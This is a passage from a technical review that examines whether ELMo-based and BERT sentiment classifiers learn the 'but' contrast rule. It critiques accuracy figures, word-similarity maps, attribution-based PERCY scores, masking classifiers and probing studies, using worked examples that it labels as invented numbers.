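Only sentences whose clauses have opposite sentiment can test whether a classifier has learned the but-rule. When both clauses have the same sentiment, as in "not only dull but endless", any program that counts negative words reaches the right label. The figure of 86.51 per cent includes both kinds of sentence.

Fewer than half of the sentences with "but" may really test the rule. *Towards Symbolic XAI* used 410 contrastive sentences from the treebank in which clause A has the opposite sentiment to clause B, and clause B agrees with the label of the whole sentence. SST-2 has 1,078 sentences with "but", so if the 410 include every sentence that qualified, they make up about four in ten.

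On these 410 sentences, a BERT classifier scored 84.63 per cent when given the full sentence and 84.39 per cent when given clause B alone, a difference of one sentence. Clause A hardly affects its accuracy, as the rule implies. But the classifier still got 64 sentences wrong when the input contained neither clause A nor "but". For BERT, the main difficulty of these sentences seems to be classifying clause B. If the same is true of the CNN, ELMo could raise accuracy on A-but-B sentences just by improving the classification of short clauses. Comparing the CNN's and ELMo's accuracy on clause B alone would show how much of the 7.8 points comes from this.

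Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023), in *A Mask-based Logic Rules Dissemination Method for Sentiment Classifiers*, built a data set of 109,919 tweets about Covid-19 that separates the two kinds of sentence. Half of the tweets contain "but", "yet", "though" or "while" between two clauses, and in half of those the clauses have opposite sentiment. They concluded from experiments on this data that contextual embeddings alone are not enough to capture such rules. But their data has its own bias. They labelled the tweets using emojis and an automatic sentiment tool, and discarded every tweet whose label broke the rule. A model that had learned when the rule fails would therefore gain no accuracy from it on this data, and could even score lower than a model that always applied the rule.

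Even a perfect score on contrasting sentences would not show how the classifier reached its answers. Gupta and colleagues compared 40 classifiers and found that accuracy had little relation to how much a classifier relied on clause B.

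## Evidence from pictures: similarity maps of the words in a sentence

Besides measuring accuracy, Krishna and colleagues examined ELMo's word vectors. Their third argument that ELMo learned the but-rule is based on coloured grids in which the vectors for words in clause A are similar to one another, as are those for words in clause B.

### How a similarity map is made

To draw such a map, we run a sentence through the model, take the vector of each word, and compute the cosine for every pair of words:

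$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each word has a row and a column in the map, and the colour of each cell shows the cosine for that pair of words. The diagonal compares each word with itself, so its cosines are always 1. Krishna and colleagues gave those cells the lowest value in the map, which leaves the full range of colours for the other pairs. In a sentence with two clauses, two bright squares appear along the diagonal if the words' vectors are similar within each clause and different between clauses.

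The sentence in Krishna and colleagues' slides is "there are slow and repetitive parts, but it has just enough spice to keep ...", with clause A before "but" and clause B after it. They mapped the similarities between its words using fine-tuned word2vec, frozen ELMo and fine-tuned ELMo. The word2vec map has no blocks, the frozen ELMo map has faint ones, and the fine-tuned ELMo map has a clear block for each clause. In the paper, they call this "indicative of ELMo's ability to learn specific rules for A-but-B sentences". In the slides, they claim that ELMo learns the scope of the conjunction, meaning which words belong to each side of it, which is a weaker claim and fits the maps better.

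The word2vec map is a weak control, because word2vec gives a word the same vector whether or not the sentence contains a "but". Blocks could appear in the map only if the two clauses happened to use different kinds of words.

Comparing the two ELMo maps is more informative, and it suggests that the sentiment labels produced much of the pattern. However, Krishna and colleagues made the frozen map by averaging ELMo's three layers, including the static one, which has no information about clauses and so dilutes any blocks. If fine-tuning gave the LSTM layers more weight, the blocks would sharpen even if the LSTMs had barely changed. Separate maps for each layer, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether the LSTMs themselves changed. Clear blocks don't seem necessary for better accuracy, since Gupta and colleagues found that frozen ELMo raised accuracy on A-but-B sentences by 6.6 points.

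### What earlier maps had shown

Krishna and colleagues took the method from Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), who used it in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* to compare three kinds of bidirectional language model: LSTMs, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. They mapped the similarities between words in one sentence, about the Russian government and a space station, at every layer of each architecture. They comment on the maps from a four-layer LSTM with frozen weights, which is related to ELMo but deeper.

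In the bottom layer, the words of a phrase had similar vectors, as in "the new international space station" and "The Russian government". In the top layer, verbs had similar vectors wherever they stood in the sentence, and the vector for "it" resembled the one for "government", the noun it refers to. Blocks therefore form around ordinary phrases too, so a block does not by itself indicate a contrast. The top layer's long-range similarities could also blur the division between two clauses, since each clause has its own verb.

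Peters and colleagues called these observations anecdotal and then tested them. To test the link between "it" and "government", they collected 904 sentences containing a pronoun and the noun phrase it refers to. Their program looked at the earlier nouns that matched the pronoun in number and guessed the one with the most similar vector. Before comparing, it subtracted the average vector of the phrase around the pronoun, because otherwise the similarity between neighbouring words obscured other similarities.

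This method was right 46.5, 46.0, 48.8 and 52.0 per cent of the time, from the bottom layer of the LSTM to the top. Picking the first noun in the sentence that matched in number was right 47 per cent of the time. The striking cell in the map therefore corresponded to a real effect, but even the top layer beat this crude rule by only five points. Krishna and colleagues left the equivalent study of A-but-B sentences to future work.

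### Turning the blocks into a number

A simple way to measure the blocks is to take the mean cosine of word pairs within a clause and subtract the mean cosine of pairs with one word in each clause. The grid below shows this calculation, with invented numbers, for four words of the running example, "the casting was not bad but the movie was awful".

| | casting | bad | movie | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
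| **casting** | – | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **bad** | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| **movie** | 0.50 | 0.65 | – | 0.70 |
| **awful** | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | – |

The two pairs within a clause average 0.675 and the four pairs across clauses average 0.525, so the block score is 0.15. But every number in the grid is 0.80 minus 0.05 for each step between the two words, so the grid contains no information about clauses. Its score is positive only because words in the same clause tend to be close together.

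An LSTM could easily produce this pattern, because it computes each state from the one before, so neighbouring words share much of their state. In the sentence from the slides, the distance between words is strongly confounded with whether they share a clause. Counting the comma as a step, two words in the same clause are on average 3 steps apart, and two words in different clauses are 9.5 steps apart.

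Comparing pairs of words at the same distance corrects for this. In the grid, "casting" and "bad" are three steps apart within a clause, while "bad" and "movie" are three steps apart across the boundary. Both pairs have a cosine of 0.65, so the apparent block disappears. Saphra and Lopez (2020) used this kind of matching on a one-layer LSTM in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*. They measured how strongly two words interact in the network's state, rather than their cosine, and found that the interaction weakened with distance. Among pairs at the same distance, it still generally weakened as the number of grammatical links between the words grew, so an LSTM can represent structure that distance doesn't explain.

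There is similar evidence for frozen ELMo. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, trained small classifiers to recover features of one word from the vector of another. They then moved the words further apart, for example by adding a relative clause and two adjectives to "The lawyer found the judge". Most features remained easy to recover, although the vector for "judge" lost a good deal of information about whether the subject was singular or plural. But *What do you learn from context?* (2019) found that a window of two words on either side recovered 79 per cent of ELMo's advantage over context-free vectors on a range of linguistic tasks. So some of the block pattern would probably remain after matching, but it could be much fainter.

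The shape of the map also helps show whether ELMo represents a boundary. Distance alone produces a bright band that fades smoothly away from the diagonal, while a represented boundary produces a sudden drop in similarity between the words on either side of it. A sharp corner at "but" would therefore be better evidence than a high block score.

Another useful comparison is a map from ELMo with random weights, since any similarity in it must come from the architecture and the input words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for claims about neural networks in general. In one of its demonstrations, a BERT with random weights yielded nominally significant correlations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences when the analysis left out the usual correction for multiple tests.

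### A boundary, but of what kind?

Even a sharp corner could be a response to a comma rather than to "but". The sentence in the slides has a comma just before the conjunction, as do most of the examples Krishna and colleagues print. An LSTM could have learned to discard part of its state at a comma, because what follows depends less on what came before. Sentences without a comma, like "propelled not by characters but by caricatures", could help separate the effect of the comma from that of "but".

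An even more useful test would replace "but" with "and" and keep everything else the same, including the comma. If the blocks are as strong with "and", the vectors mark where two clauses join, whether or not the clauses contrast. ELMo's forward LSTM reads clause A before it reaches the conjunction, so any change inside that clause's block has to come from the backward half of the vectors, even after fine-tuning.

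After fine-tuning, the blocks could also reflect sentiment. Clause A in the mapped sentence is critical and clause B is favourable. Training on sentiment labels teaches a network to separate favourable from unfavourable material, so it could push the two groups of words apart. If so, the blocks should fade in a sentence like "the plot is dull, but the acting is worse", where both clauses are negative. If they do fade, the original map would still show neutral words like "it" and "has" taking on the sentiment of the clause around them, which is information a CNN could use, but that information would not be a representation of the conjunction's scope.

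None of these tests would show which clause the network follows. The but-rule treats the clauses differently, but a similarity map can't show this, because a network that always followed clause A could produce exactly the same two blocks as one that always followed clause B. At best, the blocks show that the vectors encode the division of the sentence into two parts, which is one component of the rule. They don't show whether the classifier uses that division.

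The sample is also very small. The paper and its appendix map at most four of the about 210 A-but-B sentences in the test set, and Krishna and colleagues don't describe how they chose them. They also don't mention averaging the maps over random seeds, although they had shown how much results can vary between seeds. A block score at matched distances, computed for all 210 sentences and several seeds, would be far more convincing than a few more maps.

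### The narrow cone

A bright cell in a similarity map may mean only that all of the model's vectors are alike. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between the embeddings of words picked at random from different sentences. The average would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. It was close to zero in ELMo's static input layer, clearly positive in its LSTM layers, and almost 1 in the last layer of GPT-2, a transformer language model. Where the average is well above zero, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, a condition known as anisotropy.

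After Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average to correct for this, words in the same sentence still grew more alike in ELMo's upper layers. This general rise brightens the whole map but doesn't by itself create two blocks. The level of similarity is hard to interpret because Ethayarajh compared each word with the mean of the sentence's vectors, which includes the word itself. Even twelve vectors of equal length at right angles to one another would each have a cosine of 0.29 with their mean.

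Subtracting one average from another, as the block score does, removes whatever all pairs have in common. It doesn't undo the compression that the cone causes. Suppose that each vector consists of a part shared by all words and a part of its own, at right angles to the shared part and of the same length for every word. Then

$$\text{observed cosine}=b+(1-b)\,c$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two words' own parts and $b$ is the contribution of the shared part, equal to the random-pair average if the own parts are unrelated on average. The block score shrinks by the factor $1-b$. With $b$ at 0.9, a score of 0.15 becomes 0.015. Block scores for word2vec, frozen ELMo and fine-tuned ELMo are therefore not comparable until we correct each for its own cone. The problem can be far worse in newer models: *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between raw states of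 Mamba-130M, a small language model that, like an LSTM, carries a running state.

One correction is to subtract the mean vector before computing cosines, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) does for six recent large language models. The mean should come from a large body of text, because subtracting the sentence's own mean would force its vectors to sum to zero, which tends to make the two clauses look opposed.

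Subtracting the mean isn't always enough. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five of a vector's 768 dimensions dominated the cosine in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two other transformers. In BERT's eleventh layer, cosines computed without the most dominant dimension explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the original cosines. These "rogue" dimensions responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the input. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and one other model.

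Timkey and van Schijndel didn't test ELMo, but their results imply that a single large dimension that changed value at the comma could produce two clean blocks in the map, even if the classifier made little use of it. Their most successful remedy was to standardise each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that none could dominate. This brought the models' similarities closer to human judgements in almost every layer. Cai and colleagues had already found that the cone breaks up into clusters, within which directions are more evenly spread, as *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) summarises. A single value of $b$ for a whole layer is therefore only an approximation.

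### Colours and flattened plots

The choice of colours can hide how narrow the range of cosines is. If each map's colours run from its own lowest value to its own highest, a spread of 0.02 between cosines looks as large as a spread of 0.5. Readers need a common scale, or the numbers, to tell a strong block from a faint one.

The t-SNE method, which arranges vectors as points on a flat page and is designed to keep near neighbours together, has a similar weakness. Peters and colleagues used it to plot 3,000 labelled phrases from the first layer of their LSTM, and the phrases grouped by grammatical type. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the same plot can come from strongly clustered data and from data with almost no separation between clusters. This happens because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's output unchanged.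 The plot of phrases therefore can't show how far apart the grammatical types are. It is still some evidence that similar phrases have similar vectors, because t-SNE didn't use the grammatical labels.

Repeating a plot only partly guards against misleading patterns. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some data the clusters change from run to run, while on other data the plots are extremely stable even though they fit noise. Readers also over-interpret such plots. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpreted the distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances.

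A similarity map avoids these particular problems because it involves no random arrangement and each cell is an actual cosine. Bergam and colleagues built a data set with the same neighbours as a real genetic data set but much weaker clusters, and the t-SNE plots of the two were almost impossible to tell apart. A grid of the distances between all pairs of points, which is closely related to a similarity map, showed the difference.

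## Evidence from attribution: which clause decides the prediction

A classifier can label "the casting was not bad but the movie was awful" correctly from the word "bad" alone. To find out which words classifiers rely on, Gupta and colleagues used feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input word contributes to a prediction. A classifier that follows the but-rule should get most of its evidence from clause B. By their measure, classifiers with ELMo vectors do this more often than those with static vectors, but even the best does it for fewer than a quarter of sentences. A later study of BERT, using a different method, concluded that the model makes almost no use of clause A.

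### How attribution methods assign weights

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It deletes words at random to make many variants of the sentence, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple model that adds up one weight for every word still present. For a sentence $s$, a classifier $f$ and variants $z$, it looks for the additive model $g$ that minimises

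$$\sum_{z}e^{-D(s,z)^2/\sigma^2}\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the variant and the original, so variants that keep most of the words count for more. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly a variant's influence falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises models that use many words. If deleting "awful" typically raises the probability of "positive" by 0.5, "awful" gets a weight of about −0.5.

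SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) calculates its weights using a method from game theory. Words can be added to an empty sentence one at a time, in many different orders. A word's weight is how much the output changes when that word is added, averaged over every possible order. The weights add up to the difference between the outputs for the full sentence and the empty one.

Integrated gradients works on vectors. It starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, moves gradually to the real input $x$, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each component along the way:

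$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Attribution results for ELMo depend on which vectors the method uses. ELMo's contextual vector for "awful" already contains information about "but", so if the method starts from these vectors, the weight it gives "awful" partly reflects other words.

All three methods return one number per word, while the but-rule concerns a combination of words, since "but" cancels clause A only when clause B follows. Consider an imaginary classifier that follows the rule perfectly, and treat each clause as a single unit. Clause A alone gives a score of $a$ and clause B alone gives $b$, with positive scores for favourable verdicts. Without "but", the classifier adds the two. With "but" between them, it returns $b$. The Shapley values are then

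$$\phi_A=\tfrac{2}{3}a,\qquad\phi_{\text{but}}=-\tfrac{1}{3}a,\qquad\phi_B=b-\tfrac{1}{3}a$$

In the running example with $a = 1$ and $b = -3$, the final score is −3 regardless of clause A, yet SHAP gives clause A a weight of 0.67, "but" −0.33 and clause B −3.33. Clause A gets a weight because SHAP also uses versions of the sentence without "but", where clause A does affect the score. LIME has the same problem because it also deletes "but" from many of its variants.

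Clause B still dominates in that example. But in "the plot is dull, but the acting is worse", both clauses are negative. If each scores −2, each gets a weight of −1.33, and a model that follows the rule perfectly appears to have no preference for clause B. Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, proved more generally that SHAP scores can mislead about which features matter more than others, which is the comparison the but-rule calls for.

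### The PERCY score

Gupta and colleagues turned the word weights into a pass or fail for each sentence, and called the result PERCY (Post-hoc Explanation-based Rule ConsistencY score). They first rescale each weight $w_i$ by the classifier's own probabilities for the two labels:

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}p(+)\,w_i&\text{if }w_i\ge 0\\p(-)\,|w_i|&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the classifier is confident, words that support its label keep most of their weight and words that oppose it lose most of theirs. Each clause's total is the sum of its rescaled weights. A sentence passes if the classifier's label is correct, clause B's total is larger than clause A's, and the difference is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05). A classifier's PERCY score is the share of sentences that pass.

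Suppose a classifier gives the running example a 90 per cent chance of being negative, and LIME returns these invented weights:

| | the | casting | was | not | bad | the | movie | was | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| LIME weight | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Rescaled | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.540 |

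The attribution totals are 0.282 for clause A and 0.586 for clause B. The predicted label is correct and clause B has about twice the weight of clause A, but an ordinary t-test on the two groups of words gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the sentence fails.

### What 40 classifiers scored

In 2022, Gupta and colleagues reported PERCY scores for 16 classifiers, all built on a CNN. The following year they extended the comparison to 40 classifiers, combining two networks (a CNN and an LSTM) with five kinds of word vector, frozen or fine-tuned, with or without Hu and colleagues' distillation. The vectors came from word2vec, GloVe, ELMo, BERT and SentiBERT, a version of BERT that combines phrases along the parse tree. They reused the test data from their accuracy comparison, which consisted of 1,078 sentences from SST-2 and tweets from the Sentiment140 collection. In tweets with "though" or "while",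 clause A has to outweigh clause B.

These are the SST-2 results with LIME and without distillation. The last column is PERCY divided by accuracy, which gives the share of correctly labelled sentences that also pass the clause test.

| Network and vectors | Accuracy | PERCY | Share of correct labels that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, word2vec, frozen | 75.4 | 13.4 | 18 |
| CNN, ELMo, frozen | 81.9 | 22.3 | 27 |
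| CNN, ELMo, fine-tuned | 97.5 | 22.6 | 23 |
| LSTM, word2vec, frozen | 72.0 | 10.1 | 14 |
| LSTM, ELMo, frozen | 71.4 | 16.5 | 23 |
| LSTM, ELMo, fine-tuned | 90.0 | 12.9 | 14 |

None of the 40 classifiers reaches 25 per cent. The highest score, 24.7, belongs to a CNN with frozen ELMo vectors and distillation.

The LSTM rows help separate pretraining from recurrence. An LSTM on top of word2vec can carry the word "but" forward to the words that follow it, and it learns from the same sentiment labels as the other classifiers. Its PERCY is still below even the CNN's, which suggests that recurrence alone doesn't make a classifier favour clause B. Replacing word2vec with frozen ELMo raises the LSTM's PERCY from 10.1 to 16.5 while accuracy stays about the same, so the gain can't come from labelling more sentences correctly. On the tweets, the same replacement raises PERCY from 6.4 to 10.4. Something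 in ELMo's pretrained vectors therefore seems to shift the weight towards the correct clause. This fits poorly with Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the network on top is often what captures the structure. They concluded this mainly because distillation hardly improved the scores.

With the CNN, fine-tuning ELMo adds 15.6 points of accuracy on SST-2 but only 0.3 points of PERCY, and with the LSTM it lowers PERCY. On the tweets, it lowers the CNN's PERCY from 10.9 to 8.3. Fine-tuning on sentiment labels therefore doesn't appear to teach ELMo to rely on clause B, though this inference depends on the fine-tuned results being reliable.

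ELMo's 97.5 per cent is far above Krishna and colleagues' 86.5 and may come from leakage between rounds of cross-validation. The BERT results strengthen that suspicion. Fine-tuning raises BERT's score from 82.6 to 98.3 per cent on SST-2, but by only 2.0 points on the tweets, where Gupta and colleagues used one fixed split into training and test data. Leakage would also explain why PERCY hardly changed, since a model that has memorised a sentence's label can predict it without using clause B.

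### Does accuracy predict reliance on clause B?

Gupta and colleagues ranked the classifiers by accuracy and by PERCY and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest correlation was 0.15, so they concluded that we can't tell from accuracy whether a classifier has learned the rule.

SentiBERT has a large influence on that result. Its eight classifiers are 86 to 88 per cent accurate on SST-2, but their PERCY scores with LIME are all below 9 per cent. The correlation calculated from the published SST-2 scores is about 0.18 for all 40 classifiers, slightly above the reported maximum, and about 0.56 for the 32 without SentiBERT. So among the word2vec, GloVe, ELMo and BERT classifiers, the more accurate ones tend to rely more on clause B. SentiBERT shows that accuracy can be high without a high PERCY score, but one unusual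 family of models is not enough evidence that the two are unrelated in general.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the analysis with SHAP and integrated gradients. The rankings largely agreed, with correlations above 0.5, which they took as a sign that PERCY is robust. But for the six undistilled CNN classifiers with ELMo, BERT or SentiBERT vectors, the scores differ by almost constant amounts. The SHAP score is always 2.01 to 2.03 points below the LIME score, and the integrated-gradients score is always 3.00 to 3.02 points below it. Each gap varies by only 0.02 points, while a single sentence out of the 1,078 changes the score by 0.09 points. For word2vec and GloVe, the gap between LIME and SHAP varies from 5.0 to 6.9 points. Scores from three separate calculations would not normally differ by a constant, and the paper doesn't explain why these do. The SHAP and integrated-gradients scores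 for contextual vectors therefore add little to the LIME scores.

### Why the scores are so low

The significance test makes PERCY very hard to pass, because it compares a handful of words in one clause with a handful in the other. Suppose a classifier gave every word in the running example a weight of exactly zero except "awful". No classifier could rely more completely on clause B. Yet if we shuffled the nine weights at random, the only non-zero one would land among clause B's four words four times out of nine. A t-test gives a p-value of 0.29, however large the weight on "awful" is. (Gupta and colleagues don't name the test they used, but any test that treats the words as a random sample will have this difficulty.)

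Longer clauses help only a little. With ten words in each clause and no weight on clause A, at least four words in clause B would need equal weights for a shuffling test to give a p-value below 0.05, but many reviews express their verdict in one or two words.

This affects the comparison between ELMo and word2vec as well as the general level of the scores. A CNN with static vectors may respond strongly to one word in clause B, so that the sentence fails the test. ELMo's vectors blend each word with its neighbours, which could spread the same total weight over several words and let the sentence pass. ELMo's higher PERCY might then reflect more evenly spread weights instead of more reliance on clause B. The papers don't report the share of sentences in which clause B simply has the larger total, which would settle this. They also don't report the share in which clause A significantly outweighs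 clause B. If that share were also 22 per cent for frozen ELMo, the classifier would rely on clause B no more than on clause A.

Many of the test sentences, such as those of the form "not only A but B", don't require the rule. Gupta and colleagues give a review of *Analyze That* as one example of a correct label based on the wrong clause. The review calls the film one of those "crass, contrived sequels" that not only fail on their own but make the viewer doubt the original. Both halves are negative, and the first has the harsher words. A good reader would use both, so PERCY scores a sensible prediction as a failure. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses in this example don't contrast, but still treat it as evidence that the classifier missed the rule.

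A classifier that has no rule can also pass PERCY. A program that only adds up the sentiment of words would label "the casting was fine but the acting was dreadful, lifeless and dull" negative because clause B has more negative words, and clause B may outweigh clause A significantly. The program would do the same if "and" replaced "but".

### Classifiers built to ignore clause A

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of methods that combine neural networks with logic, recommends reporting how well a system satisfies its constraints alongside its accuracy. PERCY is a measure of this kind. Its scores would be easier to interpret if we knew how a classifier known to follow the rule would score. Two later papers by Gupta and colleagues come close to providing such a classifier.

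In the first, from 2023, Gupta and colleagues added a small network that predicts a number between 0 and 1 for each word and multiplies the word's vector by it. For "the movie is good but casting is bad", the correct mask is five zeros followed by three ones, so the classifier receives only "casting is bad". When the clauses don't contrast, the correct mask is all ones. The masking network trains together with the sentiment classifier and learns from labels marking which words to drop, so whatever it learns about the rule is explicitly taught.

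The modified version of PERCY used in this experiment covers only tweets whose clauses have opposite sentiment, uses the five highest-weighted words in each clause, and omits the significance test. The masked classifiers scored higher than plain recurrent networks, distilled ones and ones with contextual embeddings. We would expect this ranking if the measure works, since the masks remove the clause that should not decide the prediction.

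The first method often masked a clause when the two clauses agreed. In 2024, Gupta, Robles-Kelly and colleagues, in *MARKS-mech*, added a second network that estimates the probability $c$ that the clauses contrast, and used it to correct each mask value $m$:

$$m'=1-c+c\,m$$

If $c$ is 0, every word keeps its full vector, and if $c$ is 1, the mask is unchanged. For values in between, the losing clause is weakened but not removed. With $c$ at 0.8 and $m$ at 0.1, a word in that clause keeps 28 per cent of its vector. The correction raised the share of tweets with a completely correct mask from 32–54 per cent to 59–72 per cent.

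This study returned to the original idea of scoring all tweets with a contrastive structure, including those without a contrast in sentiment. The best masked classifiers had a PERCY of 13.0 per cent, while recurrent networks without a mask reached up to 11.4 per cent. Classifiers using GPT-2 vectors had the highest accuracy, up to 96.9 per cent, but a PERCY of less than 10 per cent.

PERCY misses many correct cases, as one of the classifiers that scored 13.0 shows. Its mask was completely correct on 72.2 per cent of the tweets and its sentiment label on 94.4 per cent. Gupta and colleagues describe half of these tweets as having no contrast. Even if the mask was correct on all of those, it was also correct on contrasting tweets that make up at least 22.2 per cent of the total. Even if all the wrong labels, 5.6 per cent of the total, fell on these contrasting tweets, the classifier masked the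 losing clause and gave the right answer on at least 16.6 per cent of all tweets, while PERCY passed only 13.0 per cent. Their table of counts puts the contrasting tweets at 63 per cent of the data, which would raise this minimum from 16.6 to about 29 per cent.

Besides the significance test and the partial masking, LIME itself may account for part of the shortfall. When LIME deletes "but" from a tweet, the masking network no longer hides the first clause, so that clause influences the output again and LIME gives it weight. The same problem arose with the imaginary rule-follower. Even with a PERCY below 25 per cent, the model could therefore be using the rule much more often than that.

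### Logical descriptions of BERT's predictions

*Towards Symbolic XAI* avoids the limitation to single words by splitting a classifier's output into a separate term for every combination of words:

$$f(X)=\sum_{L}\mu_L$$

The interaction between two words $I$ and $J$ can be defined as $\mu_{IJ}=f(IJ)-f(I)-f(J)$, the pair's effect beyond the sum of each word's effect alone. In "That was not bad", a standard attribution method gives high weights to both "not" and "bad". The symbolic method shows that the pair matters a great deal but neither word matters much alone.

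A sentence has too many combinations of words to read one by one, so a search program summarises them. It tries short logical formulas about which words are present or absent, and keeps the one that comes closest to being true for combinations with high terms and false for the rest, as measured by correlation. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best formula was that "delightfully" is present and "strange it is" is absent.

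The researchers applied this search to a BERT classifier on 36 sentences in which clause B agrees with the label and clause A has the opposite sentiment. The best formula included words from clause B in 83.9 per cent of cases and excluded words from clause A in 93.5 per cent. These percentages match 26 and 29 sentences out of 31, but no whole number out of 36, so a few sentences may not have been counted. The researchers concluded that BERT accounts for the contrast and ignores clause A.

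However, a program that merely adds up word sentiment would get the same description. If clause A adds −1 to the score for the correct label and clause B adds +1, with no interaction between them, then over the four possible combinations "B and not A" has a correlation of 0.82 with the score, compared with 0.71 for "B" alone or "not A" alone. The search would choose "B and not A" because clause A is evidence for the wrong label, as it is by design in every sentence in this sample.

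The symbolic method could detect the but-rule more directly through the three-way term for clause A, "but" and clause B. This term is zero in the word-adding program, while in the imaginary rule-follower it equals $-a$, which cancels clause A. The published percentages count words from the two clauses but don't show how often "but" appears in a formula, so we can't use them to tell the rule-follower from the word-adding program.

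The deletion experiment is better evidence. On 410 contrasting sentences, BERT was almost exactly as accurate when given only clause B as when given the full sentence. A program that only adds up the contributions of individual words should do clearly better on clause B alone, because clause A pulls it towards the wrong label. BERT did not, which suggests that it was already discounting clause A. Some individual predictions could still have changed, with gains and losses cancelling out in the overall accuracy.

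### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The choice of model explains little of the gap, because Gupta and colleagues tested BERT too and its PERCY with the CNN was only 20 to 23 per cent. The reliance on single-word weights is also unlikely to be the main cause, because such weights did only slightly worse than logical formulas, and far better than chance, in a test in *Towards Symbolic XAI*. The test deletes words in an order set by each method, to remove the evidence for the predicted label as fast as possible. On 170 SST sentences, the average area under the resulting curve (lower is better) was −0.39 for the symbolic method, which uses logical formulas, 0.14 and 0.42 for two single-word methods, and 3.91 for a random order.

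The two tests probably disagree mostly because they use different sentences and different criteria for success. The 410 sentences were all chosen to fit the rule, but they would make up only about four in ten of the sentences PERCY covers, and on many of the others a good classifier need not favour clause B. PERCY also requires a significant difference between two small groups of words, while the deletion experiment only measures whether accuracy changes.

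The BERT result may not hold for ELMo, since BERT has a different architecture and was itself trained on sentiment labels. But the same experiment would be easy to run on ELMo by comparing how the CNN with word2vec and the CNN with frozen ELMo each label the 410 full sentences and clause B alone. If clause A misled the word2vec classifier much more often than the ELMo one, ELMo's higher PERCY would be hard to dismiss as a side effect of how it distributes weight over words.

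## Evidence from probes: reading syntax off ELMo's layers

Accuracy and attribution measure what a whole classifier does, so they show only indirectly what ELMo contributes. A probe tests ELMo's states directly. It can support the weakest reading of the claim about the but-rule, that the information needed to apply the rule is recoverable from those states. Most probes of ELMo concern syntax, and they recover much of it, especially from the first LSTM layer, but the probe closest to the but-rule gave one of the weakest results.

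### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether ELMo's states distinguish nouns from verbs. We freeze the model, run it on sentences whose words linguists have already labelled, and save each word's state at one layer, a vector $h$ of 1,024 numbers. We then train a small classifier to predict the label from that vector alone, and score it on new sentences. The simplest probe is linear. For each label $y$ it computes

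$$\text{score}_y=w_y\cdot h+c_y$$

and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights $w_y$ and the constants $c_y$, so it can't add anything to ELMo's states. A linear probe can only add up the numbers it receives with different weights, which leaves it little room to work out the grammar for itself.

A high score means little without a comparison. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe can label it correctly without any context. Researchers therefore usually train the same probe on ELMo's static layer, called layer 0, for comparison. (Other controls are needed to check how much the probe itself has learned.)

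### Parts of speech and word senses

In the paper that introduced ELMo, Peters and colleagues trained linear probes to identify parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with hand-made parses. Accuracy was 97.3 per cent on the first LSTM layer and 96.8 per cent on the second, compared with 97.8 per cent for the best purpose-built system they listed. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports 93.3 per cent for layer 0, which represents each word without its context, so adding context in the first LSTM layer removes about three-fifths of the errors.

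To test for word senses, Peters and colleagues compared ELMo's vectors directly instead of training a classifier. They took text annotated with senses from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and averaged the vectors of each sense's occurrences. They then gave each new occurrence the sense with the nearest average, or the dictionary's first sense if the word had not appeared in the annotated text. The second layer scored 69.0 and the first 67.4 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and wrong answers. Always choosing the dictionary's first sense scored 65.9.

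"Deep contextualized word representations" concludes that ELMo's lower layer represents syntax better and its upper layer represents meaning better. The differences are small, half a point for parts of speech and 1.6 points for word senses, and both layers clearly contain both kinds of information.

### Edge probing

The but-rule depends on how parts of a sentence are related, which a test of single words can't show. *What do you learn from context?* introduced edge probing to test such relations. Each example marks one or two spans of words, and the probe has to classify the single span or the relation between the two. For example, given "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John", the probe should label Mary as the one who pushes.

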